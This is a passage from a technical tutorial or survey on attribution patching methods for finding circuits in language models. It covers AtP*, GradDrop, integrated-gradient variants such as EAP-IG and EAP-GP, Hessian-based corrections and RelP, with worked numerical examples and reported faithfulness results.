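If the nodes' effects are additive, the other nodes' effects average out and the difference estimates this node's effect. The method needs relatively few runs because each one adds information about every node.

Suppose the metric falls by 0.52 on average when a node is in the subset and by 0.50 when it isn't, so the estimated size of the node's effect is 0.02. If the standard error is 0.01, a true effect of 0.05 would be three standard errors from the estimate, and we could rule it out with about 99.9% confidence. The bound for the whole model is the smallest effect that we can rule out for every unverified node. We don't need to correct for the number of nodes, because the bound holds only if all the individual tests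 pass.

Kramár and colleagues set aside the 1,024 nodes that AtP* ranked highest and applied the test to the rest. In an example with one large missed effect, the bound settled near the size of that effect fairly early. In another, which covered a whole set of prompt pairs and had no large miss, the bound kept falling as they added samples. In this second example, the test took much less compute than verifying 1,024 nodes on every prompt pair.

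The bound assumes that effects add up. If pairs of nodes interact, the estimate for a node is off by its total interaction with all other nodes, multiplied by the chance of a node being in a subset (1%, for example). The test also assumes that the measured changes are roughly normally distributed, which Kramár and colleagues found to be mostly true. They ran the procedure only on nodes, but one could patch random sets of edges in the same way.

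### Effects that cancel

The other correction in AtP* deals with nodes whose direct and mediated effects on the output nearly cancel. Suppose that corrupting a node changes the metric by −2.00 directly and by +1.80 through later layers. The total effect is −0.20. If the gradient gets the direct part right but overestimates the mediated part by 10%, the calculation becomes

−2.00 + 1.98 = −0.02

The estimate is ten times too small, even though both parts are nearly correct. The node may then rank so low that nobody tests it.

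Kramár and colleagues' remedy, GradDrop, runs one extra backward pass for each layer of the model. Each pass sets the gradient through one layer's output to zero, which is equivalent to holding that layer at its clean output. This gives L estimates for a node in a model with L layers, and its new score is

(sum of the absolute values of the L estimates) / (L − 1)

The divisor is L − 1 because dropping the node's own layer always gives zero.

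Suppose the model in the example has 24 layers and the whole mediated effect passes through layer 15. Dropping layer 15 gives −2.00, and dropping the node's own layer gives 0. The other 22 passes still give −0.02 each. The score is then (2.00 + 22 × 0.02) / 23, or about 0.11. This is below the true size of 0.20 but more than five times the original estimate, and it moves the node up the ranking.

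On the city prompts, GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of the neurons that attribution patching had missed most badly in Pythia-12B. To check whether cancellation had caused these misses, Kramár and colleagues divided each neuron's direct effect by its total effect. This ratio is 10 in the example above. The three neurons they highlighted had ratios of 5.35, 12.2 and 0, compared with a median of 0.77 among nodes that have a direct effect. The first two ratios fit the explanation well. The third neuron has no direct effect to cancel, so its mediated effects may have cancelled each other.

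Cancellation often occurs on one prompt and not on another, so GradDrop helped less when results were averaged over many prompt pairs. The AtP* paper recommends it only for a single pair, partly because it needs extra backward passes, although reusing intermediate results roughly halves their number.

They recommend leaving out GradDrop for edges, because it would require much more computation and edge scores already separate some of the effects that a node score combines. If the mediated effect in the example passes through a single node in layer 15, the edge to that node scores +1.98 and the edge to the output scores −2.00. Both edges rank high, so the cancellation is visible.

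However, this doesn't help with the edges that lead into the original node. Their scores use the gradient at the node's input, which sums over all routes to the output, so they can still be close to zero. A search that keeps the top k edges could include both of the node's outgoing edges and leave out the edges that supply its input. Kramár and colleagues estimated how much compute their corrections would take for edges but did not test them, so their results don't show how often this happens.

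### Where the estimates are least reliable

How closely the scores match measured effects depends heavily on the kind of node. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on 100 indirect-object prompt pairs in eight models. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, scores from the ordinary gradient had a correlation of 0.006 with measured effects. The paper's own method, which changes how the backward pass treats nonlinear functions, reached 0.956 with the same number of passes, so a single backward pass was enough to predict these effects. The method's gain over the ordinary gradient was smaller for attention outputs than for MLP outputs and the residual stream.

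Kramár and colleagues suspected that attribution patching would be less accurate for whole layers than for heads or neurons, because replacing a whole layer's output is a bigger change. The evidence is mixed, and accuracy on whole layers can differ greatly between models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) tested whole layers in two models that control robots from images and written instructions. The correlation between scores and measured effects was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7, but only 0.089 in π0.5, which is not significantly different from zero.

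Researchers have also applied gradient scores to units smaller than a layer or head. A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained model that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few features plus an error term. The features are often easier to interpret than neurons, and one might, for example, be active on plural nouns. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained these autoencoders for every layer of Pythia-70M and treated each feature and each error term as a node.

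Marks and colleagues checked the node scores on 30 prompts in which the verb has to agree with a distant subject. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model must choose between "do" and "does". The scores were generally close to the measured effects. The main exceptions were the first MLP and the early residual stream, where the scores were too small. Averaging gradients along the path from clean to corrupted values reduced these errors considerably, and they used that version for their circuits.

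Other tests also showed problems near the start of the network. The docstring outliers all began at the embedding, and Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found unreliable scores for the first MLP of GPT-2 small, which acts as a kind of extension of the embedding. But the docstring scores were too large, while those in Pythia-70M were too small, so no single correction factor for early layers would fix both.

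Marks and colleagues also scored the edges between features, but they checked accuracy only for nodes. They score an edge by multiplying the change in the source feature by the source's estimated influence on the target and by the target's estimated influence on the metric. Estimating one feature's influence on another requires an additional linear approximation, which could be inaccurate even if the node scores are accurate.

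## Saturation and gradients averaged along a path

A function is saturated when a small change in its input barely moves its output, but a large change would still move it. Its gradient is then close to zero, and so is any score computed from that gradient. Attention weights are the main example in transformers. When a head puts nearly all its weight on one token, a slightly different query or key barely changes the weights, but the corrupted query or key may shift the head's attention to other tokens.

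### An attention weight close to one

A head computes a score, also called a logit, for each position it can attend to, by taking the dot product of a query and a key. A softmax function then converts these logits into weights that sum to 1. If only one key changes, the weight on it is a sigmoid function, as Kramár and colleagues point out:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here x is that key's logit minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the other logits.

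Suppose x is 8 on the clean prompt, and the corrupted key would lower it to −2. The weight falls from 0.9997 to 0.119, a drop of 0.88. The slope of the sigmoid at 8 is only 0.000335, so the gradient predicts a drop of 10 × 0.000335 = 0.003, about 260 times too little. (A second-derivative term, which some methods add, would raise the prediction only to 0.02.)

The error depends on which end of the step the gradient is taken from. At −2 the slope is 0.105, so a gradient from the corrupted run predicts a change of 1.05, which is only 19% too large. A flat region at the far end can also make a score far too large. If x goes from 0 to −20, the weight drops by 0.5, but the slope at 0 predicts a drop of 5. The metric followed the same shape in the docstring outliers, changing steeply at first and then levelling off.

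Saturation would explain why attribution patching missed so many important queries and keys in Pythia-12B. Kramár and colleagues found that corrupting many of them greatly changed the attention weights.

A wrong score on one edge can cause other parts of a circuit to be removed. The edges out of a saturated head may score high while the edges into its queries and keys score near zero. Ranking edges by score then keeps the head but drops those inputs, and pruning may remove the head as well. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) found in *EAP-GP* that, on the indirect-object task, edge attribution patching produced circuits with about zero faithfulness when it kept 1% or fewer of GPT-2 small's edges. This was partly because so many heads had no incoming edges left and were pruned.

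### Recomputing the nonlinearity

If the trouble is one known function, the obvious remedy is to evaluate that function exactly and use the gradient only for what comes after it. Kramár and colleagues do this for queries and keys. For a query, their score is

Σ over keys k of (weight on k with the corrupted query − clean weight on k) × (gradient of the metric with respect to the weight on k)

If the metric in the example rises by 3 for each unit of weight on the key, then, ignoring the other keys, the ordinary score is −0.01 and the corrected score is −2.64.

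Correcting all the queries takes about one extra attention computation, which combines the corrupted queries with the clean keys. Correcting the keys takes more computation, because each key has to change on its own while the others stay clean. With T tokens, there are T keys to change. Each change affects up to T queries, and each query has up to T weights, so the obvious procedure takes on the order of T³ operations.

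This can be reduced to T² because changing one logit leaves the softmax weights on the other keys in the same proportions to one another. We only need to compute the new weight on the changed key and divide the rest among the other keys in those proportions. In the example, the combined weight of the other keys rises from 0.0003 to 0.88, so each grows by a factor of about 2,600. Correcting all the queries and keys of a model takes less compute than two forward passes.

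On the Barcelona and Beijing prompts, this correction accounted for most of the improvement in AtP\*'s ranking of Pythia-12B's attention nodes. Kramár and colleagues recommend it for attention nodes even when scores are averaged over many prompt pairs.

MLPs saturate too, because GELU, the activation function in GPT-2 and Pythia, is nearly flat for strongly negative inputs. If corruption moves a neuron's input from −4 to 2, its output rises from about 0 to 1.95. The slope at −4 is −0.0005, so the gradient gives an estimated change of −0.003, which is far too small and has the wrong sign.

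Scores for single neurons can avoid this problem. Kramár and colleagues define a neuron's node as its output after the activation function, so the estimate doesn't involve that function. Scores for edges into an MLP can't avoid the problem this way, because the source's output passes through the activation function on its way to the metric. The correction for these edges estimates the change in each neuron's input, applies GELU exactly, and multiplies the resulting change in the neuron's output by the gradient at that output. Estimating the change in the input loses little accuracy, because everything between the source's output and the neuron's input is linear except layer normalisation.

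Both corrections take more computation for edges than for nodes. An ordinary edge score needs only one activation change per source and one gradient per target, but a recomputed attention weight depends on both the source and the target. By Kramár and colleagues' formula, edges into the queries and keys of GPT-2 small would need 8 times as many multiplications on a 15-token prompt and about 107 times as many on a 1,024-token prompt.

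The MLP correction adds no compute if every neuron is its own node. If a whole MLP is one node, each edge into it can take up to N times as much compute, where N is the number of neurons in the MLP (3,072 in GPT-2 small). This is manageable because only 1,014 of the model's 32,491 edges lead into an MLP. The compute figures are calculated rather than measured, since the experiments covered only nodes.

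Recomputing also helps only with the first nonlinearity after the source. If the saturated head is further downstream, the gradient reaching the target is already close to zero, and no correction at the target can restore it.

### Sampling the slope in several places

A more general remedy is to measure the slope at several points between the clean and the corrupted value and average the results. Sundararajan and colleagues proposed this technique, integrated gradients, in 2017 to measure how much each input feature contributes to a network's output. It works because the change in a function over a step equals its average slope along the step times the step's length. This is exact for any smooth function, however curved, so the only error comes from estimating the average with a limited number of samples.

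In the sigmoid example, five equal steps that start just after the corrupted value and end at the clean one give these slopes:

| x | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.2500 | 0.1050 | 0.0177 | 0.0025 | 0.0003 |

The average slope is 0.0751, and multiplying it by 10 gives an estimated drop of 0.75, which is 15% below the true drop of 0.88. Using only the slope at 8 gives an estimate of 0.003. Two-thirds of the 0.75 comes from the sample at 0.

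*What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) samples the middle of each step instead of its end. In the example, the points become −1, 1, 3, 5 and 7, and the estimate is 0.89, which is 1% too high. This takes the same amount of compute, but the error shrinks with the square of the number of steps instead of in proportion to it. In the example, going from five steps to ten reduces the error from 0.13 to 0.06 when sampling the ends, and from 0.011 to 0.003 when sampling the middles.

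Five steps can still miss a narrow transition. If x goes from 20 to −20, the weight drops by almost exactly 1. Sampling at one end of each of the five steps gives points at −12, −4, 4, 12 and 20. Most of the drop happens between −4 and 4, where there are no samples, so the estimate is only 0.28.

### EAP-IG

Hanna and colleagues applied the technique to edges under the name EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients). Let e be the input embeddings of the clean prompt and e′ those of the corrupted prompt. With m steps, the score is

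score(u → v) = (z′ − z) · (1/m) Σ g(e′ + (k/m)(e − e′)), summed over k = 1, …, m

As before, z and z′ are the source's clean and corrupted outputs. The gradient g at the target's input now comes from a run on the blended embeddings in the brackets. At k = m the blend is the clean prompt, so a single step (m = 1) gives the ordinary score.

Each step runs the whole model on one blend, and one backward pass then gives the gradients for all edges. With m steps, the method needs m forward and m backward passes, plus a forward pass on the corrupted prompt. Five steps take about as much compute as 16 forward passes, compared with 4 for the ordinary method. This agrees with the timings of Zhang and colleagues, who found a circuit on the indirect-object task in 12.6 seconds with the ordinary scores and 49.7 seconds with EAP-IG.

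Hanna and colleagues settled on five steps after trying between 2 and 50. To check whether m is large enough, one can add up the scores of all the edges out of the embedding. The total should equal the metric on the corrupted prompt minus the metric on the clean one, both of which are already known. For GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, Zhang and colleagues report averages of 3.80 on clean prompts and 0.03 on corrupted ones, so the total should be about −3.77. A total far from this would mean that the steps are too coarse.

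Hanna and colleagues tested EAP-IG on six tasks in GPT-2 small. The tasks were indirect object identification, greater-than, subject–verb agreement, naming the country of a given capital, choosing a pronoun for a person in a stereotyped profession, and naming a category (after ", second cousins and other", for example, the right answer is "relatives"). Circuits built from averaged gradients were more faithful than those built from ordinary gradients. Both overlapped heavily with circuits previously found by patching, so measuring overlap did not reveal the difference in faithfulness. They also repeated the comparison on GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B.

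When Zhang and colleagues reran both methods on these tasks, the gain from EAP-IG varied widely. It was largest on the capitals task, where EAP-IG raised faithfulness from 13% to 75% with 1% of the edges and from 61% to 92% with 2.5%. On the indirect-object task, it raised faithfulness from 57% to 62% with 2.5% of the edges, but ordinary scores did slightly better with 1.6%, at 53% against 50%. Ordinary scores also did better on the pronoun task with 1% of the edges, at 80% against 74%.

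### What to blend

Using the masks from Miller's formulation, the ideal path for an edge would raise that edge's mask from 0 to 1 while keeping every other mask at 0. With enough steps, the average slope along this path equals the edge's measured effect exactly. But this takes several forward and backward passes for each edge, whereas patching the edge gives the exact answer in one forward pass. Averaging saves compute only if many edges share the same path, and methods differ in how they arrange this.

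Published formulas for EAP-IG don't all describe the same computation. Hanna and colleagues blend the input embeddings, and *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes the method the same way. Zhang and colleagues write the blend in terms of the source's output, and *CircuitKIT* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) writes it in terms of the target's input.

A small example shows that the choice matters. Suppose the input e is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, the source outputs e², and the metric is the square of the source's output. Corrupting the source changes its output from 4 to 0 and the metric from 16 to 0.

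| Gradient | Average slope at the source's output | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Clean run only | 8 | −32 |
| Averaged while blending the source's output | 4 | −16 |
| Averaged while blending the input | 2.67 | −10.7 |

Blending the source's own output gives the right answer, because the path then covers exactly the change being scored. Blending the input instead gives an estimate a third too small, even with infinitely many steps. The source's output changes nonlinearly with the input, so when e is halfway, at 1, the output is 1 instead of 2. More of the samples therefore fall at small outputs, where the slope is low. So, in the limit of many steps, the original form of EAP-IG is exact only for the total over the edges that leave the embedding.

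Blending activations takes much more compute. Suppose head A is in layer 3 and head B, which receives A's output, is in layer 5. To score A, we hold its output at a blend of its clean and corrupted outputs and let everything after it respond, including B. B's response will generally not be the matching blend of its own clean and corrupted outputs, so this run doesn't lie on B's path. If we also overwrote B's output to put it on its path, that output would no longer depend on A. The gradient could not flow back from B to A, and A's score would omit all of A's effect through B.

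A and B therefore need separate runs. Only nodes that can't influence one another, such as the heads of a single layer, can share a run. GPT-2 small has 25 such groups: the embedding, 12 layers of heads and 12 MLPs. With five steps each, they need 125 forward and backward passes instead of 5. A run can start from stored activations at the layer it changes, which makes the passes about half as long on average, but their number still grows in proportion to the model's depth. Marks and colleagues averaged gradients over blended activations in Pythia-70M, where the extra computation is easier to accept because the model has only six layers.

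Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, use another shared path. (Mamba is a recurrent language model, not a transformer, but its layers also add their outputs to a residual stream.) They corrupt every edge in the model by the same fraction and raise that fraction from 0 to 1 in steps, which amounts to raising all the masks together. They found that 5 to 10 steps were usually enough, and the number of passes doesn't depend on the model's depth. However, each edge's gradient comes from a model in which all the other edges are partly corrupted too, so the score is the edge's share of a joint change, not the effect of corrupting that edge alone.

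Most people blend the input. CircuitKIT, a software library for finding and testing circuits, offers 13 methods, with EAP-IG as the recommended default. Seth and colleagues tested it on models from the GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They class the variant that blends activations as a research method and have validated it only on the indirect-object task in GPT-2.

### EAP-GP and the adaptive path

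Much of the straight line between two prompts may lie in flat regions. For one edge on the indirect-object task, Zhang and colleagues found a gradient close to zero over the first and last fifths of the path. With five steps, two of the samples then contribute almost nothing, and the average is too low.

Their method, EAP-GP (the letters stand for GradPath), chooses the path according to how the model responds:

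1. Start at the clean input.
2. Measure the squared distance between the model's output here and its output on the corrupted input.
3. Take the gradient of that distance with respect to the current input, and move a distance of exactly 1 in the direction that reduces it fastest.
4. Repeat until there are k points.
5. Average the gradients at each target over these points, and multiply by z′ − z as in EAP-IG.

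Each step goes where the output changes quickly, which should keep the path out of flat regions. The experiments used k = 5 and the same six tasks on three sizes of GPT-2, with 32,491, 231,877 and 2,235,025 edges. These are the faithfulness scores for GPT-2 small with 2.5% of the edges, or about 812:

| Task | Ordinary scores | EAP-IG | EAP-GP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 56.9% | 62.5% | 80.1% |
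| Subject–verb agreement | 75.9% | 84.6% | 96.1% |
| Pronoun | 90.1% | 91.0% | 91.1% |
| Capital | 60.5% | 91.6% | 93.7% |
| Category | 45.6% | 55.6% | 67.2% |
| Greater-than | 96.4% | 99.5% | 99.0% |

The paper's headline gain of 17.7 percentage points on the indirect-object task somewhat overstates the method's advantage. EAP-GP and EAP-IG were level at 65% with 1.9% of the edges, and EAP-GP led by 7 points with 2.2%. The gap widened at 2.5% partly because the EAP-IG circuit got worse with more edges, falling from 66% to 62%. The results on subject–verb agreement are more convincing, with EAP-GP leading by 23 points at 1% and 1.3% of the edges and by 12 points at 2.5%. On greater-than, two tables in the paper are inconsistent about which method was ahead at 2.5%, though both methods scored above 97% in each table.

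In GPT-2 XL, the methods' scores were closer together. With 3.2% of the edges, ordinary gradients scored 85.2% on the indirect-object task, EAP-IG 85.5% and EAP-GP 88.1%. EAP-GP still had a clear advantage on the category task with 0.8% of the edges, scoring 75% compared with 61% for EAP-IG.

EAP-GP took 232.5 seconds on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, almost five times as long as EAP-IG and 18 times as long as the ordinary method. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the extra forward and backward pass each new point requires. Those passes should only about double the computation, which is also the figure Seth and colleagues give, so the rest of the slowdown probably comes from the implementation.

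Zhang and colleagues define the path as ending at the corrupted input, but nothing in the update rule makes it end there. The step length is always 1, however far apart the two prompts are. In the sigmoid example, five such steps from 8 reach only 3, where the weight is still 0.95. Averaging the slopes at 7, 6, 5, 4 and 3 gives an estimated drop of 0.15, much worse than the 0.75 from a straight line. The example is a hard test, since a path in one dimension can't go around a flat region, but it shows that the method depends on the step length suiting the problem.

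Step 5 is also not a true integral. Recovering the total change along a curved path requires multiplying each gradient by the movement at that point and adding the products. EAP-GP instead multiplies the average gradient by the straight-line difference z′ − z, so its scores need not add up to the change in the metric, which rules out the check available for EAP-IG. The support for the method therefore comes more from its experimental results than from the theory of integrated gradients.

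Zhang and colleagues tried between 3 and 20 steps and found that 4 or 5 were enough and that more sometimes lowered faithfulness. They suggest that the gradient becomes small and its direction unstable near the corrupted input, while the steps stay the same length, so the path oscillates and adds noise to the average.

Another researcher's attempt to use EAP-GP failed. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, ran EAP-GP and EAP-IG on two copies of GPT-2 small that had been trained further, one of them adversarially. On 200 indirect-object prompts, the area under the curve of faithfulness against the log number of edges was 0.87 and 0.60 for EAP-IG on the two models, and −0.97 and −0.70 for EAP-GP. EAP-IG still scored higher when the circuits were built in a different way that keeps them connected.

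This is weak evidence against EAP-GP. No public reference code existed, so Elimadi wrote a new implementation from the paper's description, with a single path that all edges shared. Elimadi couldn't rule out a bug and drew no conclusion about the method in general. Still, Elimadi did not replicate the gains that Zhang and colleagues reported, and EAP-GP takes five times as long to run as EAP-IG, so EAP-IG looks like the better first choice.

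### Blends that the model never receives

All of these averages use gradients from states that don't arise in normal use, such as the blends of embeddings that Syed and colleagues suspected of causing the docstring outliers. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso raise the same concern about patching with zeros or average activations. Matched corrupted prompts largely avoid the problem, but averaging along a path reintroduces it.

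Part of the objection has a mathematical answer. The average slope over a complete path gives the difference in the metric between the two ends, which for EAP-IG are both real prompts. If the model behaves strangely on blends, the metric may rise and fall along the way, but these movements cancel in the total.

How that total is divided among the edges depends on the path. Suppose the metric is the product of two inputs, both 1 on the clean prompt and both 0 on the corrupted one. Along the straight line, each input gets a score of −½. If the path instead lowers the first input to 0 before changing the second, the first gets −1 and the second gets 0. Both paths give the correct total of −1. Patching either input alone would also change the metric by −1, so neither path recovers both measured effects. The model's behaviour on unusual blends of clean and corrupted activations can therefore shift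 credit from one edge to another without changing the total.

The objection is stronger for EAP-GP. Its path takes normalised gradient steps on the input to push the model's output towards a target, much as adversarial attacks on language models do. Elimadi's adversarial training, for instance, used ten normalised gradient steps on the token embeddings to find small changes that raise the model's loss. Such a path may leave the flat regions by moving to inputs less natural than a blend of two names.

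Averaging only the gradients from the clean and corrupted runs, which Hanna and colleagues also tried, avoids the need for blends. In the sigmoid example, this predicts a drop of 0.53. The actual drop is 0.88, so this is far better than the earlier estimate of 0.003. But the method fails when both ends are flat. If x goes from 20 to −20, both slopes are practically zero, and so is the estimate. The edge that Zhang and colleagues examined had a near-zero gradient at both ends, so only blends gave useful gradients for it.

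## Second-order terms, changed backward rules and measured corrections

Averaging gradients along a path means running the model on blended inputs. Zhang and Wang stay at the starting point and use how quickly the gradient changes there. If δ is the change in a node's output and g is the gradient of the metric at that output, then

measured effect = g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

The first term is the ordinary score. H is the Hessian, the matrix of the metric's second derivatives with respect to the node's output, and δᵀHδ measures how strongly the metric curves along the step. The remainder grows with the cube of the step's length, so for short steps nearly all of the ordinary score's error comes from the curvature term.

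In the earlier example with two sources, C squared its first input, so the second derivative with respect to that input is 2. The edge from A scored −6, and its step in that input was −1. The curvature term is therefore ½ × 2 × (−1)² = 1, which corrects the score to −5, the measured effect. The score for the edge from B goes from +2 to +3, which also matches its measured effect. Both corrected scores are exact because a quadratic has no terms beyond second order.

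We can compute the second-order term with two backward passes, without writing out the Hessian, which would have about 590,000 entries for one node at one position of GPT-2 small. The first pass gives g. The second runs through the dot product g · δ and gives the vector Hδ (a Hessian-vector product, or HVP). The dot product of δ with this vector is the number we need.

### A score for unreliable scores

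Dividing the curvature term by the ordinary score gives what Zhang and Wang call the reliability score:

R = |½ δᵀHδ| / |g · δ|

R is 1/6 for the edge from A and 1/2 for the edge from B, which equals the error in each score relative to its size. In a real model, R matches the relative error less closely because of the remainder. On Pythia-410M, a cutoff of R = 0.3 flagged 40% of the heads and neurons tested. This caught 89% of those whose scores were off by more than half, but only 36% of those flagged were off by that much.

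Zhang and Wang suggest correcting only the flagged components, and report that on GPT-2 small this gave 97% of the improvement for 28% of the compute. But R contains the curvature term, so anyone who has computed R can correct the score with one addition. Flagging saves compute only if R is approximated in a way that takes less compute, or if the correction takes more compute than the curvature term.

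Sometimes a remedy that takes more computation is necessary. For the saturated attention weight in the earlier example, R is 5, which correctly indicates a problem. But adding the curvature term barely improves the estimate, because where a function is flat, its curvature is also close to zero.

The multi-step version splits δ into K equal parts and adds up the first two terms at the start of each part. Its error shrinks as 1/K². Five steps on the attention weight give a drop of 0.95, which is 8% too large. Integrated gradients, sampling slopes at the middle of each step, gives 0.89 with half as many backward passes. Its error shrinks at the same rate, so we shouldn't expect the multi-step version to beat it by much. Zhang and Wang compared the two on nine model-task pairs, allowing ten backward passes per head. Seven were statistical ties, and the multi-step version won the other two by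 less than half a percentage point each.

### Error reductions by model

The table gives the error on the five heads with the largest measured effects, calculated as before.

| Task | Model | Ordinary score | One HVP step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Indirect object | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.8% | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Indirect object | Gemma-2-2B | 16.5% | 9.1% | 6.6% |
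| Indirect object | Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Indirect object | Pythia-410M | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% |
| Greater-than | Llama-3.1-8B | 19.5% | 7.8% | 6.5% |
| Factual recall | Gemma-2-2B | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Factual recall | Llama-3.1-8B | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Factual recall | Gemma-2-9B | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

The correction works well on the indirect-object task, except in Pythia-410M, where the steps are so large that a single correction overshoots and doubles the error.

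The multi-step version barely helps on factual recall, and curvature may not be the reason. Averaging slopes along a single head's path converges on that head's measured effect, yet ten samples still left an error of 40.6% on Gemma-2-2B, almost the same as the multi-step version. On the indirect-object task in Pythia-410M, going from 10 samples to 35 didn't reduce the error at all. Since both methods should approach the right answer but stop at about the same error, something else is probably wrong, such as a mismatch between the change being scored and the change being patched.

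Better scores changed the rankings only slightly. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, one HVP step raised the score of head 4.11, which ordinary scores had missed, to about half of its measured effect. This moved the head up to 12th place, and the top 20 then contained all 20 of the most important heads. On greater-than, five steps raised recall of the true top five heads from 70% to 83%. But Kendall's τ over all heads hardly changed on any task, and in Pythia-410M the single-step correction made the top of the indirect-object ranking worse.

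### Downstream curvature and local fixes

Zhang and Wang argue that the error comes mainly from how the rest of the network responds to the change, and that fixes at the patched component therefore can't remove all of it. In their measurements across three model families, the curvature of the metric with respect to an MLP neuron's input z was 2 to 66 times larger than the curvature of the neuron's own activation function, f″(z), and the two had a correlation of only 0.04. Using f″(z) to correct the scores gave errors above 750%, far worse than no correction.

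If that were the whole story, recomputing an activation function exactly, as Kramár and colleagues do, would miss most of the error. The comparison is weaker than it looks, though. By the chain rule,

curvature with respect to z = f″(z) × M′ + f′(z)² × M″

where M′ and M″ are the slope and curvature of the metric with respect to the neuron's output. The local part is f″(z) × M′, but Zhang and Wang write their local estimate with f″(z) alone. Multiplying the metric by ten would then make the ratio ten times larger without changing anything about the network. Since M′ also differs from neuron to neuron, the correlation could be low even if all of the curvature were local.

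Their other measurements suggest that the local part matters a lot for MLP neurons. In Pythia-410M, the median error was 35.2% when they scored a neuron at its input and 4.3% at its output. In Pythia-2.8B, it was 35.4% and 6.2%. Setting a neuron's input to its corrupted value also sets its output to the corrupted value, so the measured effect is the same either way. The two estimates differ only in whether they pass through the activation function, and that seems to account for most of the error.

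For attention heads, by contrast, the error must arise downstream, because the test used head outputs, which come after the head's own softmax. The median error was 4% to 7%, and one HVP step cut it by 72% to 90%, depending on the model. These results suggest that for an edge into an MLP, which resembles a neuron scored at its input, recomputing the activation function should remove much of the error, but not the part that arises further downstream.

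### Why patching is usually cheaper than a second derivative

A Hessian-vector product (HVP) for one node takes a second backward pass, which uses about as much compute as two forward passes. Patching the node takes one forward pass and gives the exact effect. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) reports that one HVP on Qwen3-8B took as long as about 15 patches, partly because the patches ran in batches of 16. On single neurons in Gemma-2-9B, five-step corrections for 256 neurons took 169 seconds per layer, while patching all 14,336 neurons in the layer took 125 seconds.

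The comparison with integrated gradients needs the same caution. An HVP looks fast next to integrated gradients, which Zhang and Wang estimate would take about 25 GPU-days per task with ten samples for each head of Llama-3.1-8B. But patching each of the model's 1,024 heads takes fewer passes than either method, and Zhang and Wang had to do that anyway to measure the errors.

The calculation takes little compute only if all components share one product. The direction then combines every component's change, so each component's term includes its interactions with all the others and is no longer a correction to that component's own effect.

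Zhang and Wang tested the method on edges, using a separate product for each. By the formula, one step takes at least twice as much compute as patching the edge, and five steps take about 25 times as much. They also report that scoring GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges on 100 examples took 5.8 seconds with one step. Separate products for all of these would number over three million, so the timing must be for a shared calculation and doesn't show how much compute the edge results took.

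### Relevance in place of gradients

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues keep the two forward passes and one backward pass of the ordinary method and change what the backward pass computes. Their method, RelP, borrows its rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for explaining classifiers. That technique divides the output among the components of the last layer, then divides each share among the components that feed it, and so on back to the input, while keeping the total constant. The score becomes

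(corrupted output − clean output) · ρ

where the propagation coefficient ρ takes the place of the gradient.

In practice, this is an ordinary backward pass in which the software treats some quantities as constants:

- In layer normalisation, the factor that divides the stream is constant. Nanda's version of attribution patching already does this.
- GELU is x × Φ(x), where Φ(x) rises smoothly from 0 to 1. RelP holds Φ(x) constant, so its slope is Φ(x) and leaves out the part that comes from Φ changing.
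- Where a model multiplies two signals that both depend on the input, as in the gated MLPs of Qwen and Gemma, each receives half of the gradient.
- Linear layers stay as they are.

The GELU rule is exact when the input changes to zero. At x = 2 the output is 1.95, and multiplying the RelP slope of 0.977 by a step of −2 correctly predicts a fall of 1.95, whereas the true slope of 1.085 predicts a fall of 2.17. The rule is not guaranteed to be exact for other changes. In the earlier example of a neuron whose input rises from −4 to 2, RelP predicts an increase of 0.0002 instead of 1.95. The sign is right, but RelP does not correct the underestimate that occurs when the function is flat at the clean value.

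The case for RelP is therefore mostly empirical, and it is strong in small models. RelP gave a large gain on the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, and in GPT-2 small its correlation with measured effects was 0.992 for MLP outputs, compared with 0.195 for the ordinary gradient. For the residual stream, the correlations were 0.968 for RelP and 0.753 for the gradient. RelP did slightly worse than the gradient on attention outputs, at 0.962 against 0.979. In Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, RelP did better than the gradient on all three, but its correlations were only 0.55 to 0.62. In Pythia-70M, circuits of sparse autoencoder features built from RelP scores were about as faithful as those built from integrated gradients with ten steps.

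Whether RelP and integrated gradients pick the same components depends on the setting. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) found that they shared 44 of their top 50 neurons in Pythia-1B. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) used RelP and EAP-IG to rank heads and MLPs on six tasks in five models. The average rank correlation between the two methods on a given prompt was 0.36, and only 23% of the components in either method's circuit for a task appeared in both. The EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks shared 56% of their components. Changing the method therefore changed the circuit more than changing the task did, so at least one of the two methods must be ranking many components badly.

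Those comparisons all used nodes. The evidence on edges comes from *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), which scored connections between individual MLP neurons. A version of RelP that blocks gradients through the MLPs between those neurons did best, reaching over 80% faithfulness with about 100,000 edges, a tenth of the candidates. High faithfulness doesn't show that each edge's score is close to its measured effect.

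Using RelP for edges between heads and whole MLPs would take no extra passes, because the relevance coefficient at the target's input replaces g in the edge score. The only rule to avoid is the optional one that treats attention weights as constants. Queries and keys affect a head only through its attention weights, so under this rule every edge into a query or key would score zero, and these are most of the edges in GPT-2 small. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* used the rule for its neurons, but Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did not use it.

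### Softmax redistribution

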